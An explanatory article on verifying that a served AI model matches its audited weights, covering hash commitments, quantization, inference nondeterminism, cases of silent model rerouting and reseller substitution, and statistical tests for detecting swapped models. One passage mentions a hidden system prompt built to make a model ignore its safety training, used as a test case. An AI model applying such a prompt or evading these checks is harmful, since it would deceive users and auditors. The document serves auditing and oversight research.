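# Cryptographic commitments that tie a deployed AI model to its audited weights

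## Model identity and what a commitment does

A cryptographic commitment to an AI model is a short string, often 64 characters long, computed from the numbers inside the model. Whoever publishes the string cannot later pass off different numbers as the original, because they will not match the string. Cryptographers have used commitments for decades for tasks such as tossing a coin fairly between two people who cannot see each other. Researchers now apply them to AI because companies run many models on their own servers, and the people affected see only the answers. An auditor may approve such a model in March, but nobody outside the company can see whether the same model is still running in June.

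Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, explain the problem with the example of an insurer that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to check the model's accuracy on cases the auditor chooses, while the insurer wants to keep the model secret from competitors. Suppose they find a way to do both, and the model passes. Some months later the insurer denies a customer's claim, and she wants to know whether the model that judged it is the one that passed. She has some reason to wonder, since the insurer saves money on every claim it denies. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, point out another motive for switching models, which is that better models may cost more to run, so a company has an incentive to advertise one model and serve a cheaper one.

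Four roles recur below. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the provider is the organisation that runs it and answers requests. In our example the insurer is both, but they are often separate companies, as when a hosting firm serves a model that another firm trained and released. The auditor examines the model and states what it found. The verifier checks that the served model matches the commitment. Here the verifier is the customer, though a regulator or the auditor could do the check for her.

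The auditor examined the model's weights, a list of numbers adjusted during training. The model's architecture is a fixed recipe of additions, multiplications and similar operations that uses those numbers. Together, the architecture and weights determine what the model computes. Running the trained model on an input is called inference. Customers and other companies usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts a request and returns an answer without exposing any weights.

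### Hashing a model with three weights

Suppose the insurer's model has only three weights, one for each of three yes-or-no facts about a claim: 97 points if there is a police report, 98 if there are receipts and 99 if the policy is paid up. The insurer pays if the total is at least 190. Our customer has receipts and a paid-up policy but no police report, so she scores 98 + 99 = 197 and should get her money. If the insurer lowers the third weight from 99 to 90, she scores 188 and gets nothing.

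A crude checksum could catch this. It would multiply the first weight by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3, and add the results: 97 + 196 + 297 = 590. After the change the sum is 563, so anyone who recomputes it will notice. But if the insurer also raises the first weight from 97 to 124, the sum is 590 again, and the customer still scores 188. A checksum like this catches accidental changes but not someone who is trying to get round it.

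A cryptographic hash function does the same job and resists that trick. It takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length, the hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The three toy weights, stored as one byte each, happen to be the bytes that computers use for the letters "abc", as lecture slides from Dartmouth show, and programmers use "abc" as a standard test input. *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3*, a reference page for people checking their software, therefore lists the hash of our model:

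ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad

Changing the 99 to 90 makes SHA-256 return a string with no visible relation to this one. In an example from Computer Science Wiki that uses SHA-224, a closely related function, adding a full stop to the end of a sentence flips 111 of the 224 output bits, about half. This matters for AI models because a mismatch between two hashes doesn't reveal whether one weight changed slightly or the provider installed an entirely different model.

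*Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015) describes these digests as a way to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed. Under this US government standard, which NIST publishes as *FIPS PUB 180*, a hash function counts as secure if nobody can feasibly find either a message that produces a given digest or two different messages that produce the same one. Such pairs must exist, since there are far more possible files than 256-bit strings, so security depends on their being infeasible to find.

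The second condition is the one that restrains a dishonest insurer, because the insurer chooses both models. If it could construct a fair model and a stingy model with the same hash, it could send the fair one to the auditor and run the stingy one. The choice of hash function therefore matters. According to CS 161's *Cryptographic Hashes*, a chapter of an online computer security textbook, the older function MD5 was broken years ago and SHA-1 was broken in 2017.

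### From a hash to a commitment

The plain hash can reveal weights that the insurer wants to keep secret. Three bytes allow only 256 × 256 × 256 = 16,777,216 different models. A competitor can hash every one of them on an ordinary computer, find the hash that begins ba7816bf, and read off the insurer's weights. Nobody could do this with billions of unknown weights, but a competitor that suspects the insurer of secretly using a freely downloadable model can still check by hashing that model's file and comparing the two hashes.

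The remedy is to mix in a random string. A commitment scheme is an algorithm that takes a message m (here the weights) and a fresh random string r, and returns a commitment:

com = Commit(m; r)

In the simplest version, which Luck and colleagues give as an example, the committer appends the random string r to the message m and hashes the result: com = H(m ‖ r). To open the commitment, the committer reveals m and r, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it equals com.

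The scheme needs two properties. Binding means that the committer cannot feasibly open one commitment to two different values. Formally, for every efficient algorithm A,

Pr[A outputs m, r, m′, r′ with m ≠ m′ and Commit(m; r) = Commit(m′; r′)] is negligible.

"Efficient" means, roughly, that the running time stays within reach of real computers, and "negligible" that the probability shrinks extremely fast as the scheme's strings get longer. Hiding means that the commitment reveals nothing about the committed value. The formal version is a guessing game: A picks two messages m₀ and m₁, a fair coin b decides which of them goes into the commitment, and A sees the result and guesses b. The scheme is hiding if, for every efficient A,

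|Pr[A guesses b correctly] − 1/2| is negligible,

so that A does no better than tossing a coin of its own. A plain hash loses this game at once, since A can hash both messages and see which one matches. It is still binding, though, and for a model whose weights are already public that is enough. There is nothing left to hide.

If the insurer opens the commitment to the customer in full, she can check everything, but she also gets a copy of the model. Research on this subject is largely about avoiding that. Merkle trees and polynomial commitments let a committer open a small part of a huge file, and a zero-knowledge proof can establish a fact about the committed weights without revealing anything else about them.

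### Three separate questions

The customer's worry, whether the audited model judged her claim, breaks into three questions:

- Are the weights that the auditor examined the committed weights?
- Is the provider's server running the committed weights?
- Did this particular answer come from the committed weights?

Publishing a hash does not settle any of them, even if the insurer puts ba7816bf… on its website on the day of the audit. In CS 161's example of a published hash that does work, a user, Alice, downloads a copy of Ubuntu, hashes it and compares the result with the published value. If they match, she can reasonably conclude that she has the genuine software, provided she has good reason to trust the published value. An attacker who can replace both the software and the hash will fool her.

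The insurer's customer is worse off than Alice because she has no file to hash, only a string on a web page and a letter denying her claim. The insurer may have shown the auditor the weights 97, 98, 99, published their hash, and then loaded 97, 98, 90 onto the server. Or it may have shown the auditor one model and published the hash of another that nobody examined. She cannot tell from the web page whether either happened. Binding stops the insurer from opening the string to two different models, but it does not ensure that the committed model is the one the auditor examined or the one on the server.

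Something therefore has to tie the string to the audit. An auditor who has the weight file can simply hash it and sign the hash. If the insurer will not hand over the file, it can commit to the weights first and then prove that the committed model produces the audit results. South and colleagues propose a version of this in which a developer publishes benchmark results, the hash of the weights, and a proof that a model with that hash produced the results. Even then, the customer learns only that the committed model passed the audit, and it could still behave badly on new cases.

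Showing that a server holds the committed weights requires evidence about the server itself. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can report which software was loaded into it, can provide this evidence. But it doesn't show that the same server handled a particular customer's claim. An insurer could keep one server with the audited weights for inspections and send claims to another.

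So she may want evidence about her own answer. In the arrangement that Luck and colleagues describe, the insurer sends its decision with a proof that a private model computed it from her data and that this model is the one behind the commitment the auditor approved. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for checking reward models (models that score the answers of other models during training), checks these two things separately. One check confirms that a weight value belongs to the published commitment, and the other confirms that the computation used that value. Both are necessary, because a provider that had to pass only the first could produce genuine weights for inspection and calculate with different ones.

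Providing such a proof with every answer would leave customers little need to ask what was on the server, but South and colleagues stress that proving an inference takes far more computation than running it. One less demanding option they discuss is to let customers challenge the provider over particular answers. They note that a successful response guarantees only the challenged answer, not earlier ones, though random challenges can build up statistical confidence about the rest. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing framework for large language models (LLMs), also depends on checking a sample. The provider commits to the model once, at deployment, and that commitment can stay the same for months. Each answer needs new evidence, so the provider also returns a further commitment with each response, which fixes a record of that run in case someone asks for an audit.

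### Quantization and inference nondeterminism

So far the toy model has been either the same or different. Real deployments are messier, even honest ones.

Quantization means storing weights, or computing with them, in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of the original 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16). It saves memory and money but alters the values slightly, so some answers may change.

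Whether a quantized model is still the audited model depends on how identity is defined. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines a model's identity by its family and size. A provider that advertises LLaMA-3B and serves the smaller Qwen-1.5B has therefore substituted the model, but one that converts LLaMA-3B from FP16 to INT8, or even to 4-bit integers, has not. A hash is far stricter, because quantization changes the bytes being hashed. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which proposes audits by zero-knowledge proof, hashes a bundle that includes the compiled model and its weights, so even recompiling the model changes the hash and invalidates all earlier proofs. Its proofs also apply to the quantized model rather than the floating-point original, so an auditor who tested the original would have to show separately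 that the findings hold for the quantized version.

Inference nondeterminism is a different nuisance: the same weights can give different answers to the same question. Part of the reason is that computers round. A floating-point number keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from an AI company, gives this example, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

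(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost because it is too small to register next to the huge number. Thinking Machines argues that in LLM inference, the order of addition varies mainly with batch size, which changes with how busy the server is. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but Thinking Machines says this is mostly wrong for LLM inference, because the same batch of requests gives the same result every time.

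The same model can give many different responses to the same request, even when it is set to always choose the likeliest next token (a word or piece of a word). Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two honest runs would match word for word fewer than 8 times in 100.

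So a verifier who re-ran the committed weights and got a different text would have learned very little. The article also describes software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with it all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the faster of two versions took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26. A provider would have to accept some such slowdown before anyone could check its answers by exact comparison. Otherwise the check has to allow for small numerical differences, and a dishonest provider can try to pass off a different model whose results stay within that allowance.

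## Silent model changes and faulty serving on record

The insurer that swaps its model after the audit is hypothetical, but real providers also change what their customers get without telling them, usually for less sinister reasons. A safety filter may send a request to a weaker model, or an engineer may misconfigure a server. In the cases below, nobody has proved that a provider knowingly sold one model under another's name, although a study of resellers comes close to proving this. In most of the cases, customers noticed a problem well before they could find out the cause.

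### Names that point to changing versions

A model's name may not refer to a single set of weights. Providers often offer a general name, such as GPT-5, alongside dated identifiers such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The provider can point the general name at newer weights at any time, and customers who use that name get the new version without changing anything.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got better at the task. This was an ordinary update, and the researchers could measure its effects only because OpenAI still offered both versions under dated names. Even so, someone who tested "GPT-4" in March and relied on it under the same name in June was using a model they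 hadn't tested.

### Rerouting by policy

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes as the company's most capable yet in cybersecurity. Because those skills also help attackers, automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, and affected customers could regain access by verifying their identity. But when OpenAI wrote this, only the newest alpha version of its command-line program showed users a notice that their request had been rerouted. OpenAI planned to add the notice to other clients within days.

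In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum post, a paying user describes working with Codex from the morning until it suddenly became slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found that on 12 February the responding model was gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The user also reports that the rerouting later came back, even after identity verification. This is one person's log, but it is consistent with the policy in OpenAI's public documentation. OpenAI apparently did not notify the user when it applied the policy.

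OpenAI had dealt with a similar complaint in September 2025, when it began sending some emotionally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a model other than the one the user had selected. The company said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that within hours critics found that the card described deliberately weakened answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The card stated that this intervention would not be visible to the user, whereas Fable 5 openly passed cybersecurity and biology requests to a less powerful model. The passage reproduced in *If Claude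 Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) presents the weakened answers as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break Anthropic's terms.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the card's list of methods. Anthropic could modify the prompt, apply steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal values while it runs) or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Customers had no way to check the estimate or to learn whether they were in the 0.03%. The methods matter for commitments too, since a provider can rewrite a prompt or add a steering vector without touching the committed weight file.

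Anthropic reversed the decision within about a day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for ways round it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it ship quickly with few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 11 June changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that an earlier version of the card described the original safeguard.

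This case is hard to classify. Anthropic disclosed the policy in writing on the day of release, so it wasn't a secret substitution, but the company designed the safeguard so that the people it affected would not know.

### How providers disclose fallbacks

Anthropic has since made its fallbacks fairly easy to see. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* covers two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When a classifier flags a request, the app reruns it on a less capable model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that produced it. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

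On the API, Anthropic does not switch models unless the customer asks for it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request to Fable 5 normally returns a refusal, but a customer can name up to three fallback models to answer instead. The response then reports which model produced it, though a careless reader can still misidentify the model. If Fable 5 stops partway through a streamed answer, the opening message has already named Fable 5, and the change appears only later in the stream. After a fallback, the API may also send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those answers lack the special marker for a switch, although their model field still names the substitute.

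These details have already affected published test results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ranked Fable 5 first on its index at launch with a score of 64.9, and stated that it had used Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, puts the fallback rate at roughly 8% of the index's tasks. The score therefore measures a combination of the two models. Another version of the article, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, adds that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had answered. The evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now records which model generated each piece of text.

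The provider writes all these labels itself. They are useful to a customer who trusts the provider, but a dishonest provider could put any name in the field.

### Errors in the serving software

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. On 17 September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which traces the problem to three overlapping bugs.

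One was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version of the service that could handle much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. The postmortem doesn't state whether those servers held exactly the same weights, so a check of the weights alone may or may not have caught the error.

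The other two bugs were in the software that turns the model's output into text. One, a misconfiguration introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in their code. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

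The remaining bug affected how the software chose each token. The software calculates a probability for each candidate and picks at random among the likelier ones. To find the most probable tokens, Anthropic used a fast method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to be imprecise only about the unlikely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished. Different parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision, so they produced different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate fault. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results.

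Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected its small model Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The fault was hard to track down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

Anthropic says its own tests missed the bugs because its evaluations were too noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score barely moves. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which made the reports look random. An outside verifier could also have missed the faults at their low initial rate. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, someone who checks 100 of them at random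 has about a 45% chance of seeing no fault.

Users often suspect that providers quietly lower quality when their servers are busy. Anthropic denies doing so: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The postmortem supports the denial by giving a detailed alternative explanation for the complaints, but that explanation comes from the company under suspicion and outsiders cannot verify it. Quality may well have varied with load during those weeks without anyone intending it, because the top-k fault occurred only at certain batch sizes, which vary with load.

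Complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again finds three causes, two of them deliberate changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
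- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text that a provider puts before the user's request) to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. A later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Goldman describes the changes as quiet, though Anthropic says users did see a dialog explaining one of them, the lower reasoning default. The company had tested the new system prompt for several weeks without seeing any harm, and its tests didn't at first reproduce the problems users reported. It says the API was never affected, which is consistent with all three causes being in the product built around the model. The insurer's customer would face the same difficulty if the insurer kept the audited weights but changed the model's instructions.

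In this update Anthropic also wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." About seven weeks later it released Fable 5 with the hidden limits on AI development. Those limits don't contradict the 2025 denial, which concerns only server load, but they are harder to reconcile with the broader 2026 statement.

### Other companies serving open weights

When a developer publishes its weights, any hosting company can run them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, reports in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that its K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts. Customers had no easy way to check this, according to the company, so it built a public test.

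Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains how the test developed. After the release of K2 Thinking, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. A significant portion of these came from wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its next token, so Moonshot fixed those settings on its own API. It then compared its API with other hosts on another benchmark and found a stark difference that proved widespread.

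The current version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, has six parts. The host must first pass a check that it enforces the right settings. Two tests use images, and one of them takes five minutes. A set of competition mathematics problems makes the model write at length, which exposes quantization damage and memory faults that do not show up in short tests. Another part examines tool calls, which are the model's structured requests for outside software to do something, such as run a search. The last part is a programming test that Moonshot has not released. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

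Hosts can compare their results with Moonshot's own, such as 98.4 on the mathematics problems and 91.0 on the quick image test. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of hosts, but it has an interest in the outcome because it sells access to the same models and advertises its own API as the better one. A good score shows that a host's service performs well on these tasks, but not that it runs the published weights.

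An engineer's experience with vLLM, a widely used open program for running language models, suggests that hosts can fail badly by accident. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the engineer ran an earlier version of Moonshot's test on a downloaded copy of Kimi K2. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's API had made 1,286 tool calls, all valid, while the downloaded copy made 248, of which 218 were valid.

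Most of the trouble came from the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads. The template needed a setting that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template had not declared this one. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template pasted the programming code for that list into the conversation. vLLM also required the label of each tool call to follow a strict format, such as "functions.search:2", and discarded the call if the model wrote "search:2".

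Moonshot's engineers corrected the template, and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. More than 300 calls still failed, often because the model tried to use a tool that wasn't available in that request. Moonshot's own API prevents this with an extra component, the "Enforcer", which restricts the model to the available tools. The API also tidies up the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them. A host with a perfect copy of the published weights therefore could not match the official API without the same additions.

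### Resellers and the shadow-API study

The strongest evidence of substitution concerns resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They often operate in countries where the official provider does not. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

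The researchers picked three popular services, which they call A, E and H, and tested eight models on each, making 24 combinations or "endpoints". Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a set of chosen questions and looks for the closest match in a database of known models' answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, the closest match was the wrong model:

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
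|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | correct |
| GPT-5-mini | correct | correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | correct | correct | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | correct | correct | correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | correct | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

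Another three endpoints matched the right model, but at a suspiciously large distance from the official answers.

Only four of the eleven mismatches behind the 45.83% figure point to a small open model from another developer, which is what a reseller cutting costs would choose. In four others, the closest match is a larger or newer model from the advertised model's own family. The other three are mix-ups among DeepSeek models, though two of those would still shortchange a customer who had paid for the version that reasons before it answers.

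The researchers checked their method on six endpoints of their own, three genuine and three with a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. If the 3% rate held for the resellers, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance alone does not explain eleven alarms. A separate statistical comparison of the answers also found differences from the official models in most of its tests.

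It is less certain which model each endpoint served. Services A and E both sold a "GPT-5" that LLMmap identified as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and A charged the full official price for it. Yet their scores on a hard mathematics exam were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a swap would predict a much larger gap, and suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the original on standard tests. That explanation is hard to believe here, because another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3.33% on the same exam when they ran it themselves. LLMmap may have correctly detected that the answers differed from GPT-5's but misidentified their source.

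With Gemini-2.5-flash, all three services passed the fingerprint test, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 83.82% for the official model. Zhang and colleagues guess that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply cut to save money. If so, a proof that the right weights had produced the answers would have been true but of little use to anyone relying on the medical advice. The researchers also found no link between a service's prices and its loss of accuracy.

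Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for a model sold under one name whose fingerprint matches that of another. They note that this doesn't establish intent, since a reseller could itself have bought access from a supplier who switched the model. The researchers did not ask the services for an explanation, because a warning might have changed the services' behaviour. They also do not extend their findings about the three services to the other 14. They ran the study between September and December 2025, and a service that passed then may have changed suppliers since. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

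## Testing an API from outside, without the provider's help

A customer who suspects a substitution can send the provider questions and analyze the answers, as the study of resellers did with the fingerprinting tool LLMmap. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that LLMmap's designers wanted it to ignore small changes, so it may well accept a quantized or lightly retrained copy as the original. A stricter test checks whether the API answers exactly as the advertised model would.

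One answer cannot settle this, because the serving software normally picks each token partly at random. What stays fixed is the probability of each answer. Write P(y|x) for the probability of the answer y to the prompt x, P_spec for the model the provider advertises and P_actual for whatever it serves. The tester chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x and answer y

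H₁: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for at least one prompt and answer

The tester assumes H₀ is true and rejects it only if the collected answers would be very unlikely under it. The tester sets the rate of false alarms in advance, usually at 5% or 1%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

Both hypotheses are about the model's answers, not its weights. A provider that uses the right weights can fail the test if it adds its own system prompt, and one that uses different weights would pass if they happened to give the same answers. The test therefore can't replace checking a hash of the weights, but it can catch faults that a hash check would miss.

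### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference copy of the advertised model. They measure the difference between the two sets using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a kernel, a function that scores how alike two answers are. Of the kernels they tried, the one that worked best simply counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

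Suppose the reference copy answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", while the API answers "a blue car" and "a blue van". The two reference answers agree in two positions, and so do the two API answers. Of the four pairs that mix the sets, only "the red car" and "a blue car" agree anywhere, in one position, so the average is 1/4. The estimated MMD adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them:

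MMD = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1/4 = 3.5

If both sets came from the same model, answers would be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result would be close to zero.

To judge whether 3.5 is large, the tester shuffles the four answers into two new pairs and computes the statistic again. Under H₀ it makes no difference which answers came from the API, so the true division is no more likely than any other to score highest. Four answers divide into pairs in only three ways, which score 3.5, −1 and −2.5. The true division scores highest, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3, which is far too high to support an accusation. With hundreds of answers there are too many divisions to try, so the software tries a random selection and counts how many score at least as high as the true one.

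In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared five open models with quantized versions and with watermarked versions, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern. They used 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia snippet, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the median power was 77.4%.

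The results behind that median vary widely. Many APIs return plain text rather than tokens, so the tester has to compare characters, which makes differences harder to detect. This character-level test always caught a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B but flagged an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. It caught a swap for the much larger Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the time and always caught a swap for a model from outside the Llama family.

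The kernel also compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" equally often, and another answers "red bus" or "blue car" equally often. The two models never give the same answer, but their MMD is zero because the distribution of words in each position is the same for both.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with either the full-precision weights or the 16-bit version, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the outputs of its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do. The paper prints three of Perplexity's continuations of a prompt about a book, and all three give the same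 publisher and year, while those from Meta's weights vary. A lower randomness setting could produce this uniformity even with the correct weights, and the test cannot identify the cause.

Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass is weak evidence that a provider serves unaltered weights. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded the company. The paper discloses this and states that he did the work in his Stanford capacity. The results are now two years old, which is too old to use them for choosing a host.

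### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Gao and colleagues' test sends the same prompt about ten times, which could make it conspicuous. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) looks more like ordinary use. It sends the API 100 prompts from real conversations, once each. The reference copy answers each prompt 100 times.

The tester then uses the reference copy to score all 101 answers to a prompt. At each position in an answer, the reference copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, since log 1 = 0, and unusual wording scores higher.

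Next the tester finds where the API's answer falls among the other 100. A value of r = 0.7 means that 70 of them scored lower, with any ties broken at random. If the API runs the advertised model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same source, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts the values should spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this. For n values in ascending order, r₁ to rₙ, it is

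ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

With four prompts, perfectly even values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give an ω² of 0.02. If the API's answers use less likely words and their values are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² rises to 0.61. The test raises an alarm if chance would produce an ω² at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD using 100 API calls for each, fewer than the 250 or so that Gao and colleagues used. They assumed that a dishonest provider might send only some of its traffic to a quantized substitute, and averaged each test's power over every share of diverted traffic, from none to all. A test that raised only false alarms would score about 0.05.

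| Quantized substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank-based test detects the 4-bit models better than MMD does, but neither test is much use against the 8-bit ones. A provider that halves a model's memory by going from 16 bits to 8 is therefore unlikely to be caught with 100 queries. Both tests were far better at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to make the model ignore its safety training, with the rank-based test scoring between 0.858 and 0.895 and MMD between 0.753 and 0.816.

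Zhu and colleagues also ran both tests on a few live services. Both tests detected a difference between the local copy of Llama-3.2-3B and the versions at Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of repeated trials. The results differed for Mistral-7B at Hugging Face, where MMD detected a difference every time and the rank-based test seldom did. This happened because Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, MMD's detection rate fell to 21%.

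### Tracking log-probabilities

With each token, some APIs also return the most likely candidates and the logarithms of their probabilities, known as log-probabilities. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone, so a tester needs fewer queries. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and ask for one token in return.

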